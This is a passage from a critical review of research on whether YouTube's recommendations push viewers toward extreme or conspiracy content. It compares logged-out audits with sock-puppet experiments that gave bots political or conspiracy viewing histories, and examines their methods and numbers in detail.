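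The channels available on YouTube had also changed. Ledwich and Zaitsev mention that a few of the Alt-right channels in the earlier audit were no longer on YouTube by the time they wrote.

I would therefore trust their main finding more than their wording. An anonymous viewer in 2019 was much more likely to see CNN or Fox News than a conspiracy channel, and a German audit found a similar pattern. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes how automated users in that audit followed random trails of recommendations on nine political topics, and YouTube increasingly offered them popular, mainstream videos. "Actively discourages" is a stronger claim, because a system that only favours popular videos would produce much the same flows without anyone trying to discourage anything.

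### The argument over logging in

Ledwich and Zaitsev knew that logged-in viewers might get different recommendations, but they didn't expect a "drastic difference". They based this on the 2019 paper by YouTube's engineers on the ranking system, and added that it would be odd for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to logged-in and logged-out viewers.

In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann replied that the same engineering paper explicitly describes recommendations that depend on a user's watch history, as well as on demographics, time and location. McCann thought the data were valuable but the conclusions were far too broad, and rewrote the abstract so that every finding applied only to new users without a viewing history.

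McCann is right about the engineering. YouTube could apply the same criteria to everyone and still produce very different lists, because watch history is one of the inputs. A model that ranks videos by how likely a person is to watch them may show a newcomer and a devoted conspiracy viewer different things.

The error matters most where Ledwich and Zaitsev write that even a user who is watching very extreme content will get a mixture of extreme and mainstream recommendations. This claim is about *E*(*h*, *v*), where both the history and the seed video are extreme. Their program visited the pages of extreme videos with no history, so it measured *E*(none, *v*) instead. Their only evidence for the claim was anecdotal and came from a personal account, which got videos similar to those already watched along with some mainstream ones.

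The traffic estimates have the same weakness. The formula multiplies the recommendations shown to an anonymous viewer by the views of everybody, including people with years of watch history. The 5.5 million impressions are what viewers would have seen if YouTube had shown all of them the anonymous list. People with a history are hardly a small group, since more than two billion users log in to YouTube at least once a month, according to figures cited by Laukemper (2020) in *Classifying Political YouTube Channels With Semi-Supervised Learning*.

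Still, McCann's objection limits the finding but doesn't reverse it. Most people with a viewing history have never watched a white nationalist, and if YouTube learns that someone likes cooking and football, it may show them even less extreme content than it shows a logged-out viewer. The argument from engineering papers can't establish whether personalisation increases or reduces exposure to extreme content, or for whom.

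YouTube can recommend videos without tracking a user's watch history, which is how both teams got their data. James Hale therefore went too far when he called both audits "fatally flawed" on the grounds that it can't recommend anything without that history, in Tubefilter's *This Is Why Researchers Studying Radicalization On YouTube Need To Be Logged In*, a trade-press article from early 2020. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch suggest in their Brookings commentary that the focus on personalised filter bubbles may be a red herring, since a recommender can learn to promote extremists without them. A logged-out audit is a reasonable way to test that idea.

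*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) later provided better evidence on the size of the difference. It compared the trails of up-next recommendations that 99 real users got in their normal browser window and in an incognito one. The trails were "highly dissimilar", which is evidence against the assumption that logging in changes little. But the study was about election misinformation, and two trails can be completely different without either being more extreme. Trails also exaggerate small differences, because one different video near the start can change everything after it. The two windows also differed in both account and history, and only a later experiment varied the login separately.

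### Seventeen accounts with different histories

Ledwich and Zaitsev later revisited their audit with personalised recommendations in *Radical bubbles on YouTube?*, which they published with Anton Laukemper in *First Monday* in 2022. Laukemper's 2020 master's thesis describes a pilot experiment, designed with Ledwich, that directly addresses McCann's objection.

The pilot used 17 new YouTube accounts. Thirteen each watched videos from one of the ideological groups in the original audit. The other four were controls: one watched all the groups equally, one watched them in proportion to their view counts, one watched only non-political videos, and one had no viewing history. On each daily run, each account with a history watched 13 more videos to the end.

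The program then opened the same 115 test videos on every account, five from each ideological group and 50 from YouTube's US trending page. It saved the recommendations beside each video and deleted the video from the account's history so that the test wouldn't become part of the training. It also recorded each account's homepage 100 times.

This comes close to measuring the effect of an account's history directly, because the account without a history opens the same test videos as accounts with one, such as the White Identitarian account. All 17 accounts are logged in, so the login can't explain a difference between their recommendations.

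The design uses a single account for each ideology, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a watch history from the quirks of one account. It also assumes that a video stops affecting YouTube's recommendations as soon as it is deleted from the history. If deleted videos still have an effect, the supposedly blank account adds 115 videos to its effective history each day.

Laukemper worked on software to label the recommendations and left analysing them outside the scope of the thesis. The software distinguished political from non-political channels with 96 per cent accuracy, but was much worse at identifying ideologies. On average, 63 per cent of the ideological labels it assigned were correct, and it assigned only 53 per cent of those it should have. Errors that large could easily hide a modest history effect.

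### What YouTube changed in 2019

Audits are also hard to compare because YouTube changed its recommender while researchers were studying it. In 2019 it began to demote borderline videos. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, list this among YouTube's four stated aims, along with removing harmful content, raising "authoritative voices" and rewarding trusted creators. Demoting borderline videos and promoting authoritative sources will tend to produce the pattern that Ledwich and Zaitsev found, whatever the recommender would have done otherwise.

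Comparing audits from different years can hide the effect of an account's history. Suppose a logged-out audit in 2018 found that 6 per cent of recommendations were extreme, and a logged-in audit in 2020, using an account with an extreme history, also found 6 per cent (these numbers are invented). If demotion had cut the logged-out figure to 2 per cent by 2020, the account's history would have added four percentage points, even though the two audits found the same rate.

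The policy may also affect anonymous viewers and subscribers differently. YouTube reports a 70 per cent fall in watch time for borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. Every recommendation in a logged-out audit comes from such a channel, because an anonymous viewer has no subscriptions. A fall in those recommendations might be a poor guide to what YouTube recommends to someone who subscribes to several conspiracy channels.

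However, demotion doesn't explain well why the two logged-out audits disagree, since both used data from 2019. YouTube may have extended the policy in between, but the difference between the channel list and the sidebar explains more of the disagreement.

A single measurement can't show what the policy did. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites Ledwich and Zaitsev's result as suggesting a decline in "rabbit hole" effects, but Ledwich and Zaitsev had no earlier measurement to compare it with. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tracked YouTube's default recommendations, the ones it makes without a viewing history, and found an overall fall in how often they led to conspiracy videos. According to Laukemper, the share later began to grow again. Faddoul and colleagues warn that people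 who have watched such videos could still be in a filter bubble, and that default recommendations can't settle the question of radicalisation.

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, repeated an earlier audit that had used bots with viewing histories. They expected to find that YouTube's policy changes had weakened misinformation filter bubbles, but in general they did not.

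These results fit both interpretations in Tech Policy Press' *Perhaps YouTube fixed its algorithm. It did not fix its extremism problem*. YouTube may have stopped promoting harmful content to mainstream viewers, or it may now promote that content only to the people most likely to believe it. In either case, an anonymous viewer would see very little extreme content, so logged-out audits cannot show which interpretation is right.

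### Twenty-three studies, four of them with a history

Yesilada and Lewandowsky searched the literature in late 2020 to find out whether YouTube's recommender leads people to "problematic" content. They screened 1,187 studies and kept 23. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. One of those two was Ledwich and Zaitsev's. The other tracked real viewers' browsing and found growing far-right echo chambers, but no evidence that recommendations had caused them.

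The fourteen-to-two count isn't much of a guide to extreme content. Only nine of the 23 studies were mainly about extremist or radicalising videos. Others looked at vaccines, pseudoscience or videos unsuitable for children. The reviewers assumed that all the studies were of equal quality, and the designs varied too much for them to combine the results statistically. They also counted YouTube as leading people to problematic content if it recommended more of it beside a video that was already problematic. A study could therefore count against YouTube without showing that anyone would get from a harmless video to an extreme one.

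The studies date from 2013 to 2021, so the tally also mixes results from before and after YouTube began demoting borderline videos. The reviewers found that only four of the 23 allowed for personalisation, by creating accounts and giving them search and watch histories.

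## Bots given a viewing history

In three experiments, researchers gave sock puppets on YouTube different viewing histories of far-right, partisan or conspiracy videos, then compared the recommendations that followed. The history changed the recommendations in all three, but the size of the change ranged from less than half a percentage point to about 40 points, depending on what the researchers counted and which part of the site they examined.

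### Far-right viewing on YouTube, Reddit and Gab

Whittaker, Looney and colleagues (2021), in *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, ran three logged-in YouTube accounts for two weeks in January and February 2019. All three subscribed to the same 20 channels, ten far-right and ten apolitical, such as sport or weather. In the first week, the accounts only opened the homepage twice a day, and the researchers recorded the 18 videos it offered. In the second week, each account first watched a single starting video. One account then watched ten recommended videos at each visit, seven from the far-right channels and three from the apolitical ones. Another watched seven apolitical videos and three far-right ones. The last only opened the homepage, as before.

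Two coders sorted the recommended videos into three classes. An "extreme" video had to justify or glorify violence, or describe a group of people as less than human. A "fringe" video was radical but did not justify violence, and everything else was "moderate". This definition of extreme is much narrower than the one in the logged-out audits, where a channel could qualify by calling peacefully for a white state. The coders agreed on 74 per cent of a trial sample of YouTube videos. They judged long videos by the first five minutes.

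Once the far-right account started watching videos, it was twice as likely to get extreme videos and 1.39 times as likely to get fringe ones. The mostly apolitical account was 2.96 times less likely to get extreme videos, and the idle account 3.23 times less likely, presumably compared with the far-right account. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher than moderate ones on the far-right account's homepage, with median positions of fifth and tenth respectively.

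The researchers found 85 extreme videos among the 1,443 they collected from all three accounts, or about one per homepage visit. A doubling therefore probably meant one or two more extreme videos on a page of 18.

The idle account had subscribed to ten far-right channels, so the experiment measures what watching adds to subscribing, rather than the effect of having any history at all. The extra extreme videos may have come from channels the account already followed, and Whittaker and colleagues don't report how many came from new ones. If YouTube shows subscribers more of a channel they watch every day, that is a much weaker form of amplification than introducing them to new extremists. The experiment used only one account for each kind of behaviour, so it is hard to rule out that a quirk of one account affected the results.

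The team repeated the experiment on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums called subreddits. Three accounts followed the same far-right and apolitical subreddits, and the researchers recorded the top 25 posts in each account's "Best" feed. Favouring far-right posts had no statistically significant effect on how much extreme or fringe material appeared. The only sign of filtering was that fringe posts moved down the feed of the account that favoured apolitical posts.

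A plausible explanation for the difference between the sites is that Reddit's feed drew on a narrower pool of content. YouTube's homepage can draw on the whole catalogue, and watch history is one of the main factors in what it shows. Reddit's home feed at the time came largely from the subreddits a user had chosen to follow, ordered partly by other people's votes. All three accounts followed the same subreddits, so their feeds drew on much the same posts whatever they clicked.

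But the Reddit test was also weak, because only 30 of the 2,100 posts were extreme, or about five per account per week. If the far-right account had gone from five extreme posts to ten, chance could easily have explained the rise. So the experiment can't rule out a doubling on Reddit like the one on YouTube.

Whittaker and colleagues needed a different method for Gab, a social network known as a haven for the far right, and did not use viewing histories there. They compared its "Popular" and "Controversial" feeds with its "Latest" feed, which is mainly chronological, for three topics. Technical problems at Gab limited them to five sessions. About 7 per cent of the 1,271 posts were extreme. Neither ranked feed promoted extreme posts significantly, although "Popular" placed fringe posts above moderate ones.

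*Radical Filter Bubbles* (Reed, Whittaker and colleagues, 2019), the first report on the experiment, concluded that Gab's users, rather than its architecture, drive the extremist content there. That fits the data, since a feed in order of posting had about as much extremist content as the ranked ones. However, the Gab test measured whether ranking by popularity favours extreme posts for everybody, which is an effect of the platform's structure rather than a user's history. The summary "YouTube amplifies extreme content but Reddit and Gab don't" therefore combines a positive result about history on YouTube, an inconclusive one on Reddit, and a result about popularity ranking on Gab.

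### A hundred thousand browsers with a political history

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used far more bots but did not log them in, because Google asks for a phone number to verify each account. Each of the 100,000 bots was a separate browser that kept its cookies. Each watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one of five political groups, from "very left" to "very right". Thirty seconds of a long video may be a weak signal of interest, because YouTube's ranking uses watch time.

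To place videos in the five groups, the team looked at who shared them on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing figures (*L*) and right-wing figures (*R*) those people followed, and calculated:

slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

A video's slant is +0.8 if the people who tweeted it followed 90 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones. Videos at +0.6 or above are "very right", and those below −0.6 are "very left". Because the measure is based on a video's audience rather than its content, an ordinary campaign speech that only Republicans share would count as very right.

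The main experiment compared puppets with different political viewing histories, using those trained on centrist videos as the comparison group. It did not compare them with puppets that had no viewing history.

Viewing history had a large effect on the homepage. The first recommendation was a very-right video 65.5 per cent of the time for very-right puppets, compared with 24.1 per cent for centrist puppets. Very-left puppets got a very-left video first 58 per cent of the time. The shares were lower across the eight videos visible without scrolling, where 48 per cent were very right for very-right puppets and 33.6 per cent were very left for very-left puppets. Among those eight, 8.4 per cent were very right for very-left puppets, and 4.3 per cent were very left for very-right puppets.

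Each puppet then followed a trail of 20 up-next recommendations, starting from a seed video picked at random from the training videos of all five groups. A very-right puppet therefore often started from a centrist or left-wing video. At the first step, very-right puppets were 1.7 times as likely to get a very-right video as at the seed, but by the twentieth step the ratio had fallen to about 1.37. To use an invented figure, if 20 per cent of the seeds were very right, the share would rise to 34 per cent at the first step and fall to about 27 per cent by the last. Haroon and colleagues describe this as a 37 per cent increase deeper in the trail, which is correct relative to the seed, but the puppets got fewer very-right videos at the end than after one click. For very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly level.

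The homepage therefore matched the puppets' politics much more reliably than a long trail of recommendations did. This makes sense because the homepage depends more on the viewing history, while each step of a trail introduces the recommendations linked to another video.

### More conspiracy channels, but barely more partisan

Haroon and colleagues tested in two ways whether the trails led to extremes, and the results seem to conflict.

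They first measured slant. The very-right videos that very-right puppets watched had an average slant of +0.77 at the start of the trail and +0.79 at the end. For very-left videos and puppets, the average went from −0.75 to −0.79. These changes are statistically significant, as small changes often are in a sample this large, but they mean very little on a scale from −1 to +1.

They also counted recommendations from channels on existing lists of "problematic" channels, most of them compiled for the logged-out audits by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev. These channels' share of recommendations roughly doubled, from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, an increase of only 1.3 percentage points.

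Both results can be true because slant and the channel lists measure different things. A channel devoted to QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers, may have an audience no more one-sided than that of a mainstream conservative pundit. If the puppet moves from the pundit to that channel, the problematic share rises but the slant does not change.

The slant average is also insensitive by design, because for each partisan group it includes only videos already in that group's category. The very-right average therefore can't show a puppet going from mostly moderate videos to mostly very-right ones. A change of 1.3 points is also too small to move the average much. If 1.3 per cent of the videos went from a slant of +0.77 to the maximum of +1, it would rise by only 0.003. So "no meaningful rise in extremity" means that the partisan videos did not become more partisan,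 but the puppets could still have encountered more conspiracy theorists.

Many users can see a problematic recommendation even when such recommendations are rare. Over the whole trail, 36.1 per cent of puppets got at least one recommendation from a problematic channel. As a rough check, if each of 20 recommendations has an independent 2 per cent chance of being problematic, a user has a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one problematic recommendation (1 − 0.98²⁰).

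To see how much the history mattered, it helps to compare the groups. Haroon and colleagues give the counts, from which the shares follow:

| Training history | Problematic recommendations | All recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 17,374 | 1,650,151 | 1.05% |
| Left | 15,132 | 1,634,174 | 0.93% |
| Centre | 16,101 | 1,598,058 | 1.01% |
| Right | 19,239 | 1,560,922 | 1.23% |
| Very right | 22,146 | 1,535,263 | 1.44% |

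Problematic recommendations made up a 43 per cent larger share of the total for very-right puppets than for centrist ones, but the difference was only 0.43 percentage points. The centrist puppets' rate was about 70 per cent of the very-right puppets' rate. Similarly, 40 per cent of very-right puppets and 32 per cent of centrist ones encountered at least one problematic channel. On this measure, the features the groups shared (political seeds, political training and the links between videos) account for more of the exposure than the leaning of the viewing history does.

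The five groups have a combined share of 1.13 per cent, slightly below the shares reported for individual steps, which start at 1.2 per cent. The totals may include recommendations from outside the trail, such as those on the homepage. That would lower every group's share without changing the comparison much.

The lists include white nationalists and conspiracy theorists, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, the group that includes Joe Rogan. Few people would call all of these extreme. The lists are also incomplete. At the first step, 37.9 per cent of the recommended channels appeared somewhere in the earlier audits' full lists, whether or not they were classed as problematic, but by the twentieth step only 21.6 per cent did. Haroon and colleagues think this drop in coverage explains why the problematic share began to fall after the tenth step, and that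 the true figures are probably higher.

An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, concluded that YouTube directs users, especially those on the right, to "increasingly radical content". The published version no longer claims that recommendations become more ideologically radical. It makes the narrower claim about problematic channels, which the numbers support better.

Two smaller tests bear on why right-leaning puppets got more of these channels. In the first, just over thirty puppets watched a balanced mix of videos (40 per cent very left, 20 per cent centrist and 40 per cent very right), but their homepages leaned heavily to the right. In the second, puppets watched only Fox News or only the liberal news channel MSNBC. Their first recommendations almost always matched the channel's politics, but few came from the channel itself (21 of 176 for Fox News and 23 of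 184 for MSNBC). Although they had watched only mainstream news, these puppets also met more problematic channels as they followed the recommendations. The system seems to have generalised from each channel to others with a similar audience, as expected if it relies on co-viewing.

Haroon and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm. That isn't settled, since Chouaki and colleagues cite another audit that found recommendations in the United States leaned left, even without a watch history.

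### Twenty accounts that watched conspiracy videos

Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, returned to using logged-in accounts. In May 2021 they created 20 new Google accounts by hand, using prepaid SIM cards, each of which Google blocked after two or three accounts. Each account played 15 videos, on average a little over half of each one, and after each video the researchers recorded the first 20 recommendations on the account's homepage.

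Five accounts followed each of four strategies. The baseline accounts watched random videos that were not about conspiracies. A second group ignored YouTube's recommendations and watched random conspiracy videos from a fixed collection. The last two groups each began with five similar conspiracy videos from the collection and then chose from YouTube's recommendations. One group picked the video most likely to be about a conspiracy from the up-next list, and the other did the same on the homepage.

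The researchers trained a program to label the recommendations, using videos from about 7,000 channels that Ledwich and Zaitsev had classified. They gave every video its channel's label. On test videos, the program scored about 0.9 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of conspiracy videos a program finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

Schellingerhout and colleagues report ratios to the baseline and differences in percentage points. Together these imply a baseline of about 6.7 per cent, which gives the following averages over the 15 videos:

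| What the accounts watched | Conspiracy share of homepage | Videos out of 20 | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random non-conspiracy videos | 7% | 1.3 | 1 |
| Random conspiracy videos | 25% | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Conspiracy videos from the up-next list | 32% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Conspiracy videos from the homepage | 42% | 8.4 | 6.3 |

All three conspiracy strategies differed significantly from the baseline. Accounts that followed recommendations had significantly more conspiracy videos on their homepages after watching four videos, and accounts that ignored recommendations did after six. For accounts that chose from the homepage, the share of conspiracy videos there reached 58 per cent after seven videos and then stayed between 46 and 60 per cent.

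The ratios need more caution than the differences. At the tenth video, the homepage strategy had almost 17 times the baseline's share, but the baseline share must have been about 3 per cent, or roughly three of the 100 videos on five homepages. One or two more in the baseline would have cut the ratio sharply. Labelling errors matter too. If the program wrongly flagged 5 or 6 per cent of ordinary videos, most of the baseline would consist of mistakes. Errors would have to be far larger, and differ between the groups, to produce a gap of 19 to 36 percentage points.

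It is less clear whether following YouTube's own recommendations makes the effect stronger. The averages are higher for the accounts that did, but among the conspiracy strategies the only significant difference is between choosing from the homepage and watching random conspiracy videos. With five accounts in each group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference. The accounts that used recommendations may also have higher averages because they watched more typical conspiracy videos, since they picked the video most likely to be about a conspiracy while the random accounts took whatever came up in the collection.

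The 15 accounts with conspiracy histories then watched 15 non-conspiracy videos each. The share of conspiracy recommendations fell gradually but stayed significantly above the baseline in most measurements, so the effect of these histories took much longer to fade than to develop.

### Watching the opposite

Researchers have also given bots histories of misinformation, which overlaps with extreme content but is not the same. Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, used more than 150 Google accounts. Each account in the viewing experiments watched 20 videos that promoted, debunked or took no position on one of five subjects: 9/11, chemtrails (the belief that aircraft spray chemicals on the population), the flat earth, the moon landings or vaccines. In a shorter account of the work, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation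 present in algorithmically curated content*, Juneja and Mitra (2020) write that watching misinformation led to more of it in the recommendations for every subject except vaccines. Their detailed comparisons are more mixed. In the five videos below the top up-next recommendation, the accounts that had watched misinformation got the most of it for 9/11 and chemtrails, but the least for the flat earth and vaccines. For the moon landings, the accounts that had watched misinformation and those that had watched debunking videos both got more misinformation than those that had watched neutral videos. The accounts were also watching different videos when the researchers recorded the lists, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the history from that of the current video. In an audit of pseudoscience, *It is just a flu*, Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) also found that watch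 history substantially affected recommendations.

Tomlein and colleagues tested whether the effect of such a history can be undone. In March 2021 their logged-in bots, with cleared histories, watched 40 videos promoting one of the same five conspiracy theories and then 40 debunking it, for up to 30 minutes each, with ten runs per subject. For 9/11, the share of misinformation among the top ten recommendations beside the videos rose from 14 to 43 per cent, then fell to 13. For vaccines it rose from 2 to 13 per cent, then fell to zero. The scores for the other three subjects didn't get significantly worse in the first phase, so there was little to undo. The falls are hard to attribute to the history alone, because the later recommendations appeared beside debunking videos. The homepage is a cleaner test, which Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) added in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm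 for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, an extended analysis of the same runs that relied partly on automatic labels. Misinformation about chemtrails rose from 2 to 10 per cent of the homepage and then fell to 1, but for 9/11 it rose from 3 to 19 per cent and fell only to 15. Much of the overall improvement came suddenly with the first debunking video, which suggests that the latest video strongly affects recommendations.

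The rise for 9/11 is one of the few results in this literature that comes close to separating the effect of structure from that of viewing history. The bots had watched only one or two videos at the start, so the initial 14 per cent approximates *E*(none, *v*) for a seed that promotes a 9/11 conspiracy theory. After about 40 such videos, with the bots still on pages of the same kind, the figure had risen by 29 points to 43 per cent. A newcomer to one of these videos would thus have seen a fair amount of misinformation beside it, and the viewing history roughly tripled that amount.

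Conspiracy recommendations mostly faded for Tomlein's bots but persisted for Schellingerhout's, perhaps because Tomlein's bots went on to watch debunking videos while Schellingerhout's watched random ones. A debunking video about chemtrails shares its subject with the conspiracy videos, so watching it can lead the system to recommend other debunking videos instead. A random video on another subject adds a new interest without replacing the old one. If this is right, someone who loses interest in conspiracy theories and takes up gardening may keep seeing conspiracy videos for longer than someone who starts watching rebuttals. The number of videos watched in the second phase may also matter, since Tomlein's bots watched 40 and Schellingerhout's watched 15.

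### Single-minded bots that do as they are told

The histories in all these experiments are much more uniform than most people's. Haroon's puppets watched 100 videos of one political leaning, and Schellingerhout's conspiracy accounts watched little or nothing except conspiracy videos. Whittaker's far-right account also watched some sport and weather, but seven in every ten of its videos were still far-right. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* criticises histories made up only of misinformation because they often don't reflect how real users behave.

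A uniform history probably exaggerates the speed and size of the effect. If a user's history consists of 15 conspiracy videos, the system has little evidence of other interests on which to base its recommendations. Schellingerhout and colleagues accept that the lack of competing interests may explain why the change was so quick and lasted so long. A real viewer might watch 15 conspiracy videos among hundreds about football and cooking, and none of these experiments shows what YouTube would recommend to that person. Researchers have since given bots the histories of real users to get round this problem.

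The bots' histories are also short, which could bias the results the other way. A committed viewer may have spent years watching, liking and commenting on conspiracy videos and subscribing to channels. Most of these bots only watched videos, and Haroon's played only 30 seconds of each training video. The bots also visited only YouTube, whereas Chouaki and colleagues found signs that reading articles on other websites slightly changes the recommendations.

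Bots also choose videos by a fixed rule. The sock puppets in Haroon and colleagues' study always accepted the up-next recommendation, and the researchers say the resulting trails show what would happen if users did the same. Two of Schellingerhout's groups searched every list for the video most likely to be about a conspiracy, which is more like the behaviour of a determined enthusiast than of someone being led astray. Each choice became part of the viewing history used to generate the next list, so some of what looks like the recommender's influence came from the researchers' rule. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* gives the limits of sock puppets as a reason for studying real people whose views became more extreme.

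Following recommendations can't explain the whole effect, however. Schellingerhout's accounts that watched randomly chosen conspiracy videos ignored YouTube's recommendations, yet conspiracy videos still came to fill a quarter of their homepages. That share was about 6 percentage points higher for accounts that chose videos from the up-next list, and about 17 points higher for those that chose from the homepage. Part of the 17-point difference may come from the homepage accounts picking more typical conspiracy videos.

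Another difficulty is that none of the three main experiments had a comparison user with no history. Whittaker's idle account had far-right subscriptions, Haroon's centrist puppets had watched 100 political videos, and Schellingerhout's baseline accounts had watched ordinary videos. This may be unavoidable for the homepage, because YouTube now shows fresh browsers no recommendations there until they have watched something. But watching ordinary videos could itself push conspiracy videos off the homepage. If so, the conspiracy accounts differ more from the baseline than they would from a newcomer, and the effect of history is smaller than these figures suggest.

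## Changing the history, the starting video and the login one at a time

The bot experiments disagree about how much a viewing history matters, but they also differed in their starting videos, in how long the bots watched, and in whether accounts or cookies held the history. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, changed these choices one at a time. They didn't count extreme videos, so their results can't settle whether a history leads to more of them. The results do show which choices alter YouTube's recommendations, and this helps in deciding which audits are comparable.

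### Trees that grow in step

Each sock puppet began by watching one of two sets of 32 videos. The niche set came from Reddit forums for fringe views, such as r/climateskeptics and r/theworldisflat, and averaged 25,000 views per video. For the mainstream set, the researchers searched YouTube for the same topics, with phrases like "flat earth debunked", and took the most popular results, which averaged 5.9 million views. The two histories covered the same subjects but differed in both stance and popularity.

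Each puppet then opened one of two seed videos on unrelated subjects. An earlier version of the paper, *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* (2023), describes them. The niche seed was a fringe video about illegal immigration with 7,100 views. The mainstream seed, with 3.8 million views, was about "Slapgate", when the actor Will Smith hit a presenter at the Oscars.

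YouTube offered at least 40 recommendations beside each video, and each of those led to 40 more, so a full tree ten steps deep has 40¹⁰ paths, or about ten quadrillion. Each path also needs its own puppet, because a puppet that went back to try another branch would have the first branch in its history. So the team followed only five paths per tree, using five identically trained puppets at the same time. One puppet always took the top recommendation, one always took the last, and three took positions in between, mostly near the top.

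YouTube's catalogue changes constantly, so each tree was paired with one in the other condition that reached the same position within a few seconds. All the puppets ran from the same location and connected to the same YouTube server address.

Even identical puppets get somewhat different lists, partly because YouTube tests new features on some users and not others. To allow for this, Chandio and colleagues compared trees from the same condition as well as trees from different conditions:

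effect = average difference between conditions − average difference within a condition

If two trees with different histories differ by 5 million views on average, and two with the same history differ by 3 million (both numbers invented), the effect of history is 2 million views. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) had used a similar check on Google Search, with pairs of identical accounts. Real users' results were 11.7 per cent more likely to differ from a control account's than two control accounts' results were to differ from each other.

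For each list of recommendations, the team measured the average number of views, the similarity of topics (judged from titles and descriptions), and the mix of channels, which they expressed as entropy in bits. The entropy is zero if one channel posted every video. With equal shares, eight channels give three bits, and each doubling of the number of channels adds one bit.

### One seed against 32 videos

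The table below shows the popularity results in millions of views. The last column gives the effect after subtracting the noise, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average views, mainstream version | Average views, niche version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Mainstream seed | 7.15 | 4.94 | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) |
| History | Niche seed | 4.32 | 1.80 | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) |
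| Seed | Mainstream history | 10.71 | 7.78 | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) |
| Seed | Niche history | 4.93 | 1.72 | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) |

The history and the starting video both affected the recommendations, and the starting video seems to have had the larger effect. Chandio and colleagues call this a "recency bias", meaning that the most recent video can outweigh a long history. In line with this, recommendation lists further apart on the same path had less similar topics. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the algorithm favours content similar to what the user is currently watching.

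The evidence that the seed had a larger effect than the history is weaker than the last column suggests. Without the subtraction, the two effects are much closer. Changing the seed moved the averages by 2.93 and 3.21 million views, and changing the history moved them by 2.21 and 2.52 million. The averages are also noisy. The first and third rows both include trees with a mainstream history and a mainstream seed, but these averaged 7.15 million views in one set of four trees and 10.71 million in the other. That gap of 3.56 million between identical set-ups is larger than any effect in the table. Running the trees in step should remove some of this noise, but the intervals may still be too narrow because each comes from comparisons among only eight trees.

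The history had about twice as much effect when the starting video was niche as when it was mainstream, and the intervals for the two effects don't overlap. An audit that used only mainstream starting videos would therefore have found a smaller effect than one that used only niche ones.

Some of the "recency bias" probably comes from how the recommendation graph links videos, not from a system that remembers a user's whole history and gives recent viewing more weight. Topic matching and co-viewing link the up-next list to the current video for everyone, so the list would change a great deal with the seed even if the system ignored viewing history. The comparison also isn't strictly between one video and 32, because the effects are averages over ten steps. The seed is the current video only at the start, and after that it matters mainly because it led the puppets to different videos.

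The mix of channels changed significantly in only one of the four comparisons. For puppets with the niche history, the niche seed gave 3.44 bits and the mainstream seed 4.02, equivalent to about 11 and 16 equally common channels. This is the narrowing people expect of a "rabbit hole", but it appeared only when both the history and the seed were niche. Chandio and colleagues suggest that few people may make videos on such topics, in which case any list of videos about them would come from few channels.

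The recommended topics also differed by seed. Puppets that started from the mainstream seed got celebrity scandals, health science and videos about the Bible. Those that started from the niche seed mostly got news, most often from Fox News, and political commentary from figures as far apart as Jordan Peterson and Noam Chomsky. The mainstream seed occasionally led to Peterson and Fox News, but the niche seed didn't lead to any of the mainstream seed's main topics.

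None of this shows that the niche puppets got more extreme recommendations, because a pottery channel may have very few views and a conspiracy theorist as popular as Alex Jones may have a great many. The topic measure has a similar limitation. According to the 2023 version, it would treat a text against vaccines and a text refuting it as very similar. The published version uses a better language model, but it still measures similarity of topic rather than stance, and the two histories differ mainly in stance.

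### Choices that made less difference

Chandio and colleagues also varied how much of each training video the puppets watched, from all of it down to a tenth, and found no significant differences. They suspect that a video starts to influence recommendations once YouTube counts it as viewed, which may take about 30 seconds. If so, Haroon and colleagues' bots, which watched for 30 seconds, probably watched for long enough. But one of the intervals runs from −3.52 million to 1.53 million views, so watching time could still have a fairly large effect.

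The depth of the tree did matter. Across all 96 trees, the average recommendation had 13.73 million views at the first step and 5.97 million at the tenth, and the mix shrank from the equivalent of 24 channels to about nine. Two audits of YouTube with the same puppets and seeds could therefore get quite different results if only one of them went past the first click.

Chandio and colleagues think that choices like these may explain why Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube leaned right while another audit found the opposite. The two audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how long the bots watched, and which seeds they used. In Chandio and colleagues' own tests, neither watching time nor using cookies instead of accounts made a detectable difference, so the seeds seem the most likely explanation of the three.

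### An account or just a cookie

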